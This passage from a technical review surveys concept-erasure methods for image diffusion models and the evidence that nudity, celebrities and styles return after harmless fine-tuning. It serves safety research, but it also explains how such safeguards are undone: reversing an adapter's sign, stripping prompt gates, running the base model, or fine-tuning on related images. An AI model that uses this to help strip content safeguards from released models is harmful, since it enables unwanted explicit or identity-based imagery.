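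Whole classes of object were harder to erase. Across ten objects, ESD-u lowered the rate at which a classifier recognized the erased object from 78.2% to 12.6%, but accuracy on the other nine also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. Erasing French horns cut their recognition rate from 99.6% to 0.4% but lowered accuracy on the other objects to 49.4%. The classifier still recognized churches in 54.2% of pictures after an attempt to erase them. In some failures the model dropped only a distinctive detail, such as the cross on a church or the ribs of a parachute, and still drew the rest. Pham and colleagues measured a recognition rate of 0.2% for ESD on ten objects, compared with 12.6% here, so ESD figures from different set-ups are not interchangeable.

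ESD's suppression extends somewhat beyond the exact wording it trains on. Gandikota and colleagues erased paraphrases such as "Famous Tower in Paris" and then prompted for the Eiffel Tower by name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 pictures from the base model and in 38 on average after the edit.

Later papers mainly criticize the loss for what it omits. It sets the prediction for one concept and has no term for any other. *CRCE* (2025) criticizes it for ignoring related concepts, and *All but One* (2023) reports that it tends to replace the erased concept with something unrelated and to disturb the layout and meaning of other pictures. Both complaints fit the formula, which moves the prediction away from the concept without specifying what it should move toward.

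The 2023 paper also claimed that users could not bypass the erasure even with access to the weights. Its experiments never changed the weights after the edit, so they could not support that claim.

### The same objective in an adapter

LECO, a software project from June 2023, applies ESD's objective to a low-rank adapter. The index Ecosyste.ms lists the ESD paper as the project's homepage. Training updates only the matrices A and B in W₀ + BA. Setting the edit strength to zero recovers the base model, so one copy of the weights can provide both the target and the prediction under training. According to documentation hosted by Mintlify, the method needs no training images, and users can apply or remove the finished adapter when they generate pictures. A developer releasing weights would instead merge the adapter into them.

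The next step was to make the adapter adjustable. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, trained adapters that move a picture along a scale, for instance from young to old. The target for a subject s, such as "person", is

target = ε(z, s) + η[ε(z, c₊) − ε(z, c₋)]

where c₊ describes the attribute to strengthen and c₋ the one to weaken. Unlike ESD, this gives the picture somewhere to go. To suppress a concept, a developer would put it in c₋ and a harmless alternative in c₊.

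A slider for age can easily change a person's apparent race, because the two are entangled in the training data. *Concept Sliders* therefore repeats the bracketed difference for each attribute in a list of those to preserve. To preserve race, it compares old and young people of the same race, so the difference mostly reflects age. The paper also finds that training without the low-rank limit gives less precise edits and worse pictures.

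Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion XL, a larger U-Net model, and tested image editing rather than safety. For the age slider, the CLIP score for the intended change rose by 3.93, compared with 1.10 for an earlier editing method. The pictures also stayed closer to the originals, scoring 0.06 against the earlier method's 0.15 on LPIPS, which measures how different two images look. To preserve the layout, the program switched the adapter off for the first few steps of generating each picture.

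A user can strengthen the effect by raising the edit strength, whereas ESD requires retraining at a higher η. But a negative strength reverses the effect, so an adapter that reduces nudity can also increase it. Publishing that adapter as a separate file therefore creates the same kind of hazard as publishing the adapter used in a subtraction.

### A one-dimensional adapter with a gate

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, reduced the rank to 1 and added explicit protection for other concepts. Their adapter, called SPM, changes a layer's output to

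y = Wx + (r·x)s

The vector r measures how much of the concept is present in the input x, and s is the signal that cancels the concept. The adapter adds about 0.05% to the model's size.

The two-coordinate layer diag(2, 1) from the subtraction example shows the benefit of training r and s separately. With r = (1, 0) and s = (−2, 0), the layer's output for the concept (1, 0) becomes zero, and the output for the related input (0.6, 0.8) loses its first component, as it does with subtraction at α = 2. If r is (1, −0.75) instead, the concept still gives zero, but r·x for the related input is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so its output stays at (1.2, 0.8). Subtraction could not do this at any strength. However, the output for the unrelated input (0, 1) changes from (0, 1) to (1.5, 1). With only two coordinates, preserving the output for one of these inputs means changing it for the other. Real layers have far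 more coordinates, which gives training more options, but a rank-1 adapter still can't meet every requirement at once.

SPM's erasing loss is ESD's with a chosen substitute concept in place of the empty prompt. A second loss, latent anchoring, penalizes any change in the predictions for other concepts. The training program samples those concepts with a probability proportional to

(1 − |cos(c, c_target)|)^k

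where cos is the cosine similarity between the two text embeddings. At k = 2, a concept with similarity 0.1 to the target comes up 81 times as often as one with similarity 0.9. Lyu and colleagues intend this, because they want synonyms of the target to fade along with it. It also means that close neighbours which a developer would like to keep get the least protection.

During generation, the gate multiplies the adapter's signal by either the CLIP similarity between the prompt and the concept's name or the share of the name's tokens that appear in the prompt, whichever is larger. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a prompt about a swirling night sky over a village in the style of Van Gogh. Its CLIP similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, but the prompt contains the full name, so the adapter applies at full strength. If a prompt describes the style without naming the painter, the adapter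 may apply at only partial strength.

Because the gate depends on the prompt, a developer can't fold it into fixed weights. It has to run as extra code, which anyone with the model can remove. The adapter without its gate can still go into the weights, at the price of affecting more of the other concepts. (Lee, Lim and Chun (2025), in *Localized Concept Erasure for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, propose a gate that aims to change only the region of a picture where the target appears.)

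Lyu and colleagues also transferred trained SPMs to other models without retraining, which they report is more than 160 times faster than erasing the concept in each model separately. Transfer is useful because popular open-weight models have many fine-tuned versions.

### Up to a hundred concepts at once

If a developer erases many concepts one after another, later training can undo or distort the earlier results, while training them all together makes them interfere with each other. To address both problems, *MACE*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues, trains one adapter per concept and then combines the adapters.

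They first deal with a leak in the text encoder. Each word's embedding absorbs information from the words before it, so whatever follows "airplane" in a prompt carries traces of the airplane. In one demonstration, they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore adjusts the matrix W_k, which computes the attention keys, so that the surrounding words give the same keys as they would in a prompt about the sky:

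minimize Σ‖W′e_f − We_g‖² + λ Σ‖W′e_p − We_p‖²

Here e_f is the embedding of a surrounding word in the airplane prompt, e_g is the embedding of the same word in the sky prompt, and the e_p are embeddings whose keys should not change. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula solves it without gradient training. The same method updates the value matrix.

Next comes the adapter. MACE has the base model generate eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks the region M in which the concept appears. Training then reduces the attention that this region pays to the concept's words:

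loss = Σ‖A ⊙ M‖²

where A is the attention map of one of those words and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The training concentrates on noise levels between 200 and 400 out of 1,000, late in the generation of a picture. At earlier stages a face has only a vague outline that many people share, and changes there would affect everyone called Bill when the target is Bill Clinton.

Finally, a second least-squares problem finds one set of weights that reproduces each adapter's output on its own concept while leaving the outputs for the e_p unchanged. In a test that aimed to erase 100 celebrities and keep 100 others, a face recognizer identified the erased people in 4.3% of pictures and the others in 84.6%. A simpler version, which added the adapters in a weighted sum and trained evenly on all noise levels, lowered recognition of the erased people to 0.08% but also lowered recognition of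 the others to 32.2%.

MACE produces an ordinary set of weights, with no gate or extra model to run, which suits an open-weight release. Unlike methods that need only the concept's name, it requires eight finished pictures of the target, which may be illegal for some concepts, though they are harmless for one like an airplane.

### Setting the adapter's influence for each prompt

Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *UnGuide*, start from the observation that a suppression adapter also changes pictures that have nothing to do with its target. Their adapter uses an ESD-like loss, with a harmless replacement such as "a person wearing clothes" in place of the empty prompt. At each generation step, they run the base model and the adapted model side by side and mix the two guided predictions:

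ε = u ε_base + (1 − u) ε_adapted

The weight u depends on the prompt. The program partly denoises several random latents and measures the gap between the base and adapted models' predictions, then does the same for an empty prompt. If the gap is larger than for the empty prompt, the program assumes the prompt contains the erased concept and sets u = −1. For example, if the base model predicts 0.7 and the adapted model predicts −0.3, the mixture is −0.7 + 2 × (−0.3) = −1.3, which is further from the concept than the adapted model's own prediction. For other prompts u is 1 or 2, and at u = 1 the mixture is the base model's prediction.

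UnGuide needs the unsuppressed base model to run, which makes it unsuitable as a safeguard for published weights. Anyone who has the files to run UnGuide can run the base model alone instead. A company that keeps the model on its own servers wouldn't have this problem.

The table below combines Stable Diffusion 1.4 results from Lu, Wang and colleagues and from Polowczyk and colleagues. The first three columns give the percentage of pictures that CLIP classified as the requested object, averaged over ten objects. The fourth gives the number of exposed body parts in pictures generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts.

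| Model | Erased object | Its synonyms | Other objects | Body parts detected | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 | 743 | 31.3 |
| ESD-x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 | 315 | 30.7 |
| ESD-u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 | 123 | 30.2 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 | 111 | 29.4 |
| UnGuide | 6.5 | 7.7 | 98.7 | 31 | 29.6 |

In this test, MACE and UnGuide clearly suppress the erased object better than ESD and do less damage to other objects. The gap between MACE and UnGuide means little, because CLIP assigned every picture to one of ten objects. If its guesses were spread evenly, it would still label a picture showing none of the ten as the erased object about 10% of the time.

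The body-part figures count detections, and one picture can contain several, so they are not exposure rates. The detector also counts feet, bellies and armpits, and feet account for 39 of MACE's 111 detections. UnGuide's lead on this measure is large enough to be interesting, but its good scores on harmless prompts are partly a result of its design, because for most of those prompts the pictures should come from the base model without suppression.

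### Side effects

Ten everyday objects are an easy test of collateral damage, since objects like a cat and a truck have little in common. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They combined 79 objects with sizes, colours and materials to get 5,056 prompts, from "car" to "small red wooden car", and generated four pictures for each. Erasing "car" should remove all the cars without affecting buses.

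They tested six erasure methods, among them ESD, SPM and MACE. The percentages below are for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with CLIP as the judge.

| Model | Erased concept and its variants | Concepts to keep | Attribute moves to another object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |

These figures are much worse than those in the methods' own papers. MACE kept 97.4% accuracy on other objects in its own test and 55.5% here. Much of the difference probably comes from the prompts, since the damage was greatest for concepts close to the erased one, and a test on ten dissimilar objects includes few of those.

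Suppressing a concept also failed to suppress its variants. Models that no longer drew a bird when prompted for "a bird" still drew one when prompted for a red bird. When Saha and colleagues erased the broad concept "vehicle" and prompted for particular vehicles, the models still drew vehicles in 92 to 95% of pictures with all six methods. Erasure worked somewhat better for kitchen items and indoor objects, which still appeared in 57 to 66% of pictures. Erasing "blue couch" also left the models unable to draw a blue chair, which should have been unaffected.

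The last column of the table shows how often an attribute of the erased object moved to another object. The prompts asked for two objects and gave the erased one an attribute, for example a wooden bench and a bird. With the bench suppressed, the attention for "wooden" moved to the bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. The base model makes this mistake in 35% of cases, and suppression raised the rate to around 60%.

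Erasing the variants one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once. For "couch" and "teddy bear", models still drew the object after a single edit that covered all 63 variants. After sequential edits, they drew at most couch-like shapes and no teddy bears.

The study covers only objects and visible attributes, so its results may not hold for nudity or a painter's style. Its limitations paragraph describes the methods studied as closed-form and free of fine-tuning, but the tables include ESD, SPM and MACE, which all involve training. Saha and colleagues report similar patterns on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but these share the U-Net design.

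### FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and few-step models

*Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a paper about offensive text inside generated pictures, calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because that model uses a flow-matching sampler. As a statement about the existing software this may be right, but the objective itself carries over. In a flow-matching model, the noise prediction equals z plus (1 − t) times the velocity prediction v. Putting this into ESD's target gives

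v_target = v(z, ∅) − η[v(z, c) − v(z, ∅)]

which is the same formula with velocities in place of noise.

In principle, ESD can also work on a guidance-distilled model, which has learned to output the guided prediction directly. With the earlier numbers and w = 6, such a model would give 3.7 for the concept and, if distillation has not changed the unprompted prediction, 0.2 for the empty prompt. ESD's target at η = 1 is then 0.2 − (3.7 − 0.2) = −3.3, the same value an ordinary ESD model produces after guidance.

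Choosing which layers to train is a more serious problem. FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention, so the division between ESD-x and ESD-u has no direct equivalent. MACE's least-squares step assumes that the text embeddings entering each layer are fixed, but in FLUX they change from block to block. MACE's attention loss may transfer more easily, because EraseAnything++ found that attention maps in FLUX still depend linearly on the text embeddings.

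Methods that rely on timing are harder to use with few-step models, which are trained to finish a picture in a handful of steps. MACE concentrates on noise levels from 200 to 400, and a model that takes four evenly spaced steps, at 1,000, 750, 500 and 250, enters that range only once. Concept Sliders leaves the adapter off during the first steps, and UnGuide, for nudity, compares predictions after 10 of 50 steps. Neither procedure has an obvious equivalent in a four-step model.

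*FlowErase-RL* (2026) treats erasure in flow-matching models as reward optimization, where training raises a score instead of matching a fixed prediction. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small adapter on a few before-and-after examples, running it at both positive and negative strength, so that one sign turns the lights in a scene on and the other turns them off. This shows that a low-rank adapter can learn a reversible direction in a FLUX model, but turning off lights is a much narrower task than suppressing nudity. The suppression rates measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 also don't show what the same methods would achieve on FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or a few-step model.

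### Compared with subtraction

The clearest practical difference is that subtraction requires pictures of the unwanted content and, for a while, a model trained to produce it, whereas ESD and LECO require only a name that the model knows. If the concept has no such name, as with the face of a private individual, subtraction has the advantage, because a few photographs are enough to train the adapter.

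Direct training also has a natural stopping point, because the loss reaches zero when the prediction equals the target, whereas a task vector gives no indication of how far to subtract. A developer can also add terms that protect chosen concepts, as SPM and MACE do. With plain subtraction, the developer can adjust only the edit strength and the choice of layers.

Subtraction withstands unusual prompts better than direct training does. A task vector trained with empty captions acts on the concept however the prompt describes it, while training against a name works best near that name, as the red birds example shows. However, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found that subtraction does more damage to unrelated concepts.

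Subtraction and direct training typically fail in different ways. Subtracting too much makes a model draw many things badly, which a test on ordinary prompts will reveal. A model trained against a concept's name can pass that test and still draw the concept when the prompt adds a colour or asks for a particular kind. A developer who trains directly against a category as broad as nudity would therefore need to test many specific descriptions, because a low exposure rate for the general term is weak evidence that the model suppresses them too.

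## Does suppression survive ordinary further training?

Suppression often does not survive ordinary further training. Researchers have repeatedly suppressed a concept in Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the model on harmless images without the concept, and found that the model generated it again. The amount that returns ranges from almost nothing to nearly the base model's level, and depends heavily on the suppression method. None of these experiments used a subtracted adapter.

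### Seven methods and four kinds of content

Suriyakumar and colleagues made the broadest comparison. They suppressed content in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, fine-tuned each resulting model, and measured how often the content appeared before and after fine-tuning. The methods were ESD, UCE, MACE, SDD, EraseDiff, SalUn and SHS. SDD trains the model to predict the same noise for the concept's name as for an empty prompt, which is ESD's target at η = 0. EraseDiff treats erasure as two nested optimization problems. SalUn and SHS first look for the weights that most influence the concept and then train those.

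The four tasks were to suppress 100 celebrities; the film character Iron Man; cars, ships and birds; and unsafe content (hate, self-harm, violence and harassment). Suriyakumar and colleagues then fine-tuned on pictures from the same domain as the suppressed content, but without that content. After suppressing the 100 celebrities, for example, they used 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. They trained an adapter except after UCE, where they trained all the weights.

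The table gives the percentage of pictures in which an automatic judge found the suppressed content, before and after fine-tuning.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
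| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Fine-tuning almost completely undid ESD's suppression of celebrities and objects. MACE's suppression weakened much less, and UCE's hardly changed on any task. SDD has no result for unsafe content because it had ruined the model's pictures before any fine-tuning.

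The figures from before retraining matter as much as the change. SalUn left the objects recognizable in 83% of pictures, so there was little suppression to lose. UCE's stability on unsafe content also means little, because the classifier flagged 65% of the pictures from the start. The Iron Man results come from only five prompts and are very uncertain (MACE's figure is 26.7%, plus or minus about 17 points).

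Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results for the three methods tested on it. With ESD, the rate for celebrities rose from 29.1% to 92.9% and the rate for unsafe content from 15.5% to 78.0%. With UCE, the rate for celebrities again stayed below 1%, while the rate for unsafe content rose from 65.2% to 71.5%.

The fine-tuning images were more closely related to the suppressed concepts than Suriyakumar and colleagues' phrase "seemingly unrelated" suggests. Portraits of other film stars are about as close to a suppressed film star as harmless data can get. In the Iron Man task, the fine-tuning prompts used the same five templates as the test prompts, with other characters' names filled in. The experiments show that a user can bring a concept back without training on it, but they don't show that unrelated images, such as pictures of furniture, would have the same effect.

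### What affects how much returns

Very little further training can weaken suppression. Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the amount of training for a model in which MACE had suppressed ten celebrities. The recognition rate for those celebrities reached 16% with 50 training pictures. With 250 pictures, it reached 12% after 20 training steps.

The number of concepts suppressed at once mattered only for ESD, where suppressing more led to more re-emergence. For ESD on the celebrity and Iron Man tasks, editing the cross-attention layers provided most of the resistance to re-emergence, and editing the other weights as well added little.

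UCE's suppression withstood several kinds of fine-tuning. Training an adapter restored none of the suppressed celebrities. Training only the cross-attention layers, or all the weights, never raised the average rate above 0.4% for models with 5, 10 or 100 suppressed celebrities. Suriyakumar and colleagues conjecture that this is because UCE rewrites the attention matrices to map a celebrity's name directly to something broader, such as "a person". MACE instead redirects the surrounding words and then trains an adapter, which may leave more for fine-tuning to undo.

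Lu, Kriplani and colleagues could still use textual inversion to bring the concept back in most pictures after UCE, so the model can evidently still draw it. Harmless fine-tuning doesn't reconnect the concept's name to that ability, but this doesn't show that UCE removes the concept more thoroughly. A method can resist further training without resisting unusual prompts, and vice versa.

A suppressed object can also appear when the prompt doesn't mention it. In one example, a fine-tuned MACE model generated a car in response to "a photo of an airplane". Suriyakumar and colleagues call this incidental resurgence and counted cases that had not occurred before fine-tuning. The highest average rate was 0.77%, for SDD, in a test of 2,000 prompts. SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff showed no cases. A small test would probably miss an effect this rare.

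### Nudity after training on anime pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues did not include nudity in their unsafe category. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested nudity directly in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. They also trained ESD and SDD as low-rank adapters, which makes their results more relevant to suppression adapters.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of anime-style pictures. The first showed Pokémon and no humans, the second came from the series *Naruto*, and the third had 1,000 illustrations without explicit nudity, some of them mildly suggestive. They checked the pictures by hand and made sure the captions contained no harmful words. They then measured exposure rates on explicit prompts and on vaguer ones that also tend to produce nudity.

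| Model | Before fine-tuning | After Pokémon | After *Naruto* | After suggestive set | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| ESD, full fine-tuning | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 | 27.4 |
| ESD adapter | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| SDD, full fine-tuning | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 24.8 |
| SDD adapter | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 | 29.1 |

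In the first row, the control, training on the same pictures slightly reduced nudity in the base model, so the models probably did not learn to draw it from those pictures. In the suppressed models, the rate of nudity rose every time.

Some of the suppression survived fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the ESD adapter cut the base model's exposure rate by 92%. Afterwards, the average rate with the adapter was still about two thirds lower than that of a base model fine-tuned on the same pictures. For the SDD adapter, the reduction fell from 93% to 43%.

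Suppression also weakened on prompts that describe people without asking for nudity. The SDD adapter's exposure rate on these prompts rose from 1% to 19% after training on the suggestive set. That was higher than the untouched base model's 14%, although the same training also raised the base model's rate, to 23%.

The detector sometimes mistakes balls or fruit for breasts, and Kim and colleagues warn against reading anything into small differences. Most of the increases in the table are much too large for such mistakes to explain.

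Other content also returned. On prompts for violent and otherwise harmful scenes, a classifier flagged 41.4% of the ESD adapter's pictures before fine-tuning and 66.6% afterwards, compared with 82.0% for the base model. Van Gogh's style visibly returned too, although the CLIP score for his paintings rose only from 0.171 to 0.199, compared with 0.313 for the base model. The new anime style simplified the pictures, which may have kept the score low.

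In a separate test with the Pokémon pictures, Kim and colleagues found one combination in which later training did not raise the share of pictures classified as unsafe. They suppressed nudity with ESD by full fine-tuning and then trained an adapter on top, and the unsafe share went from 9.20% to 8.92%. The exposure rate rose only from 1.80% to 2.28%, which detector errors could explain. When both the suppression and the later training used adapters, the unsafe share rose from 3.90% to 20.02% and the exposure rate from 0.74% to 5.78%.

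Kim and colleagues suggest that suppression adapters may revert more easily, possibly because their low rank makes them remove the content more aggressively. Their larger table gives mixed support for this. After fine-tuning, the ESD adapter still had a lower exposure rate than full ESD, while the SDD adapter had a higher one than full SDD. The ESD exception involves only one method and one dataset, so it isn't a good basis for recommending a particular combination.

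### Signatures in FLUX.1

Kim and colleagues also tested FLUX.1 [dev], the open-weight version of FLUX.1. When prompted for a signed portrait, the model produced a signature in only 3% of its pictures. After they trained an adapter on the Pokémon set, which contains no signatures, the rate was 25%. After training on the suggestive illustrations, a few of which have signatures or watermarks, it was around 30%.

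This result matters because most of the other evidence comes from old U-Net models, but it is hard to interpret. Black Forest Labs had not disclosed what safety training FLUX.1 [dev] received, and Kim and colleagues only presume that somebody trained it away from signatures. Another possible explanation is that drawings carry signatures more often than photographs do, so a model that shifts towards drawings may start to add them. It would help to apply a known suppression adapter to FLUX and measure how often the suppressed output appears before and after harmless training.

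They also report that FLUX.1 produced more explicit pictures after fine-tuning. They show selected examples from 100 generated pictures but give no exposure rate, so the signature test is their only FLUX experiment with a measured effect.

### Later tests

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, studied how the re-emergence of a suppressed concept builds up as training continues. They fine-tuned suppressed Stable Diffusion 1.4 models on ten other concepts one after another, starting with the closest to the target. When the target was golf balls, the sequence ran from golf clubs to piano keyboards. They generated the fine-tuning images with a different model and used a classifier to remove any that contained the target.

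The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the classifier found the target, before and after fine-tuning on all ten concepts. Receler inserts small adapters and trains them against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Golf ball | Dog | Van Gogh | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 → 54 | 18 → 100 | 8 → 44 | 24 → 73 |
| MACE | 0 → 15 | 28 → 49 | – | 16 → 70 |
| UCE | 1 → 11 | 0 → 5 | 31 → 53 | – |
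| Receler | 0 → 4 | 0 → 22 | 0 → 13 | 0 → 61 |

George and colleagues count a concept as revived only if the classifier finds it in at least 30% of pictures and the CLIP score comes within 0.02 of the base model's. By that rule, MACE and Receler resisted the return of nudity because their CLIP scores stayed low, even though the detection rates rose to 70% and 61%, respectively. The detection rate is surely more relevant to a developer concerned about nudity, though this test used only 20 prompts.

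Receler's results on the other three targets show that adapters are not always fragile. How a developer trains the adapter also seems to matter.

The same procedure can give different results in different studies. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) applied it to golf balls and Van Gogh's style in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. UCE failed to suppress golf balls in the first place, leaving a detection rate of 80%, but reduced Van Gogh's style to 11%. George and colleagues had found rates of 1% for golf balls and 31% for Van Gogh. Aladawi and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of the settings and how the text embeddings were formatted. Developers therefore can't rely on published results to judge a method's durability and have to test the particular model they will release.

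Aladawi and colleagues also compared two versions of ESD: ESD-u, which leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, and ESD-x, which trains only those layers. After ESD-u, golf balls returned with only 50 fine-tuning pictures, and Van Gogh's style returned considerably later. After ESD-x, golf balls took longer to return than with ESD-u, and Van Gogh's style did not return by their criterion. They propose that ordinary fine-tuning changes many of the same weights as ESD-u and so can reverse its edits more directly. They also propose that a style takes longer to recover than an object because the network stores it across more components. Two concepts are too few to establish either claim.

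### Why suppressed concepts return

Kim and colleagues found that suppression weakened before the model learned the anime style of the Pokémon training set. The share of unsafe pictures rose steeply early in training, while the model's pictures still bore little resemblance to the set. This happened with both full fine-tuning and adapters.

They take this as a sign that the weights first move back towards the base model and only then towards the new style. The timing fits that explanation, but the evidence is indirect because they tracked the pictures and did not report how far the weights were from the base model at each stage.

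To find out what the adapters had learned, they subtracted each one from the base model. Subtracting the suppression adapter produced explicit pictures even from a milder prompt, as expected if the adapter encodes "less nudity". Subtracting the new adapter, which they had trained on Pokémon on top of the suppressed model, unexpectedly reduced nudity somewhat, even when the prompt explicitly asked for it. The new adapter had apparently learned "more nudity", the inverse of the suppression adapter.

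For this experiment they show a handful of pictures and no rates, but they report rates for a second test. They trained two adapters on the same five photographs of sneakers, one on top of the suppressed model and one on the base model. They then loaded each adapter onto the base model, without any suppression, and used an explicit prompt. The adapter trained on the suppressed model produced harmful pictures 62% of the time, and the other adapter 32%. Since the photographs were identical, the difference must come from the suppression present during training.

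A toy calculation shows how these results could be consistent. Suppose a single number measures how strongly the model responds to the concept. The base model's response is 2 and the suppression adapter contributes −2, so the suppressed model's response is 0. Suppose also that training on some harmless set moves the response to 1.5, wherever it starts.

| Adapter trained on | What it learns | Added to the base model | Subtracted from the base model | Added to the suppressed model |
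|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed model | +1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Base model | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The first row matches the experiments. Adding the adapter to the suppressed model brings the concept back. Subtracting it from the base model weakens the concept, and adding it to the base model makes the concept stronger than it originally was. However, the calculation assumes that harmless pictures pull the response back near its old value, without explaining why they should.

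One explanation is that the harmless pictures and the suppressed concept share features. Let g be the gradient of the error on the harmless pictures and g_c the gradient of the error on pictures of the concept. A small training step of size λ changes the second error by about

−λ g·g_c

If g·g_c is positive, training improves the model's ability to generate the concept even when the training data doesn't contain it. Aladawi and colleagues attribute re-emergence to this kind of alignment. Training on portraits of one actor could easily improve the model's portraits of another. The connection between Pokémon and nudity is less obvious, although both require outlines, poses and smooth coloured surfaces.

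Suppression usually makes a model somewhat worse at generating harmless pictures, and fine-tuning may improve them most quickly by undoing part of the suppression. This is another possible explanation for the early rise in unsafe pictures, but none of these studies tests it separately.

Both explanations require the network to retain some ability to draw the concept. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports something similar in classifiers, where many methods appear to remove a class but leave its internal features in place, mostly just no longer matched to the final layer. This makes it plausible that a small change could restore a suppressed concept in an image generator too, but the classifier result supports that only by analogy.

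### What the linear analysis proves

Suriyakumar and colleagues tried to derive re-emergence mathematically in a much simpler model, where one matrix W predicts the noise. They write the noisy picture as

z = √q x + √(1 − q) ε

where x is the picture, ε is the noise and q runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the clean picture. (They call this quantity α, which here already means edit strength.) The training loss is the average of ‖Wz − ε‖². The argument then goes as follows.

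1. The gradient of the loss is 2E[(Wz − ε)zᵀ], where E means the average over pictures and noise.
2. The picture and the noise are independent, so the average of εzᵀ is √(1 − q) I, where I is the identity matrix. The average of zzᵀ is qΣ + (1 − q)I, where Σ is the covariance of the fine-tuning pictures (assuming they average to zero).
3. The gradient is therefore 2W[qΣ + (1 − q)I] − 2√(1 − q) I.
4. Let C be the set of directions that represent the suppressed concept, and suppose suppression has set W's output along C to zero. The first term then vanishes along C and the second remains, with a size of 2√(1 − q) in each direction.

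So the first training step already changes weights that suppression had set to zero. The size of the change depends on how sharply the loss curves. Along a direction where the fine-tuning pictures have variance σ², the curvature is 2[qσ² + (1 − q)], and dividing the gradient by it gives the weight at which the loss is lowest:

w = √(1 − q) / [qσ² + (1 − q)]

The weight changes more when the variance is smaller. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that even a small gradient can have a large effect in directions where the fine-tuning pictures vary little.

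They also claim that any overlap at all between the fine-tuning data and the suppressed concept is enough to cause some re-emergence. Their bound on the gradient is

‖gradient along C‖ ≥ 2√(1 − q) √γ

where γ is the smallest overlap between C and any direction in the fine-tuning data. This does not support the claim. If the data contain even one direction unrelated to the concept, γ is zero, and the bound only states that the gradient has a size of at least zero. Harmless datasets nearly always contain such a direction.

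The fourth step gives a stronger result because it doesn't assume overlap. In this model, the weights along C change whichever pictures are used for fine-tuning, but a change in those weights does not mean the concept has come back.

If q = 0.64, then √q = 0.8 and √(1 − q) = 0.6. The model predicts the noise as wz, then estimates the clean picture along this direction as (z − 0.6wz)/0.8.

| Fine-tuning pictures along the concept's direction | Weight after training | Estimate of the clean picture |
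|---|---|---|
| Vary as much as the original data (σ² = 1) | 0.60 | 0.8z |
| Vary a quarter as much (σ² = 0.25) | 1.15 | 0.38z |
| Do not vary (σ² = 0) | 1.67 | 0 |

In the last row the weight changes the most, yet the model removes everything along the direction as noise, so the concept does not appear in its images. The concept returns only to the extent that the fine-tuning images vary along the same direction.

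That makes intuitive sense, and it fits the celebrity results, since other people's faces vary in many of the features that make up a suppressed face. But the model has no prompts, layers or nonlinear functions, and Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to nonlinear models. Experiments have established that concepts return after harmless training, and Kim and colleagues have decent evidence that the new adapter partly cancels the old one, but why harmless pictures lead to that cancellation in a real network is still conjecture.

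### Detaching the suppression adapter during training

If the new adapter learns to cancel the suppression adapter, an obvious remedy is to keep the two apart during training. Kim and colleagues call their version Modular LoRA:

1. The developer trains a suppression adapter, ΔW_safe, on the base model W₀.
2. Before any further training, the user detaches it and trains the new adapter, ΔW_new, on W₀ alone.
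3. To generate pictures, the user attaches both:

W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_new

The order matters because the result of training depends on the starting weights. In the toy calculation, an adapter trained on the base model learns −0.5. The suppression was absent during that training, so the adapter did not learn to undo it, and the combined response is 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5.

This worked well on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures below are exposure rates.

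| Suppression adapter | Before fine-tuning | Attached during training | Detached, then reattached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 4.5 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| SDD | 3.7 | 29.1 | 1.8 |

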